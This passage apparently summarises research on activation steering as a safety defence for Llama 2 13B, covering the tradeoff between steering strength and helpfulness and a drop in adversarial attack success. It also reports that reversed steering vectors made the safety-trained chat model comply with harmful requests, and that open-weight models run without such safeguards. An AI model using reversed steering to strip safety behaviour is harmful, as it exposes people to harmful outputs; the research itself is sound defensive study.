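where c and v depend on the model and the question. With P₀ = 0.8 and c = v = 0.5, the limit is 89% without steering, 82% at r = 2.5 and 37% at r = 10. For small r, doubling the strength roughly doubles the improvement in behaviour but quadruples the loss of helpfulness. Gentle steering is therefore a good bargain, while the strength needed against a very effective prompt could ruin the model for ordinary use.

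Results from Llama 2 13B followed both curves. A strength of r = 2.5 was enough to turn the model's average behaviour score from negative to positive, with a moderate loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The size of m is less certain. Fitting the theorem's curve to the behaviour scores gave values between 0.5 and 3, but estimates from the internal states gave 0.1 to 0.4. At r = 2.5, the lower range would reduce the odds of harm by a factor of 1.6 to 7.4.

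These tests used plain harmful requests and racist statements, not prompts designed to defeat the steering. The paper cites an earlier experiment, though, in which steering reduced the success rate of adversarial attacks from 50% to less than 15%. The researchers also used the opposite vectors to make the safety-trained chat version of the model comply with harmful requests.

Classifiers and steering protect a model only while the developer controls the computers it runs on. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without either, so its only protection against a harmful prompt is whatever training has built into the weights.
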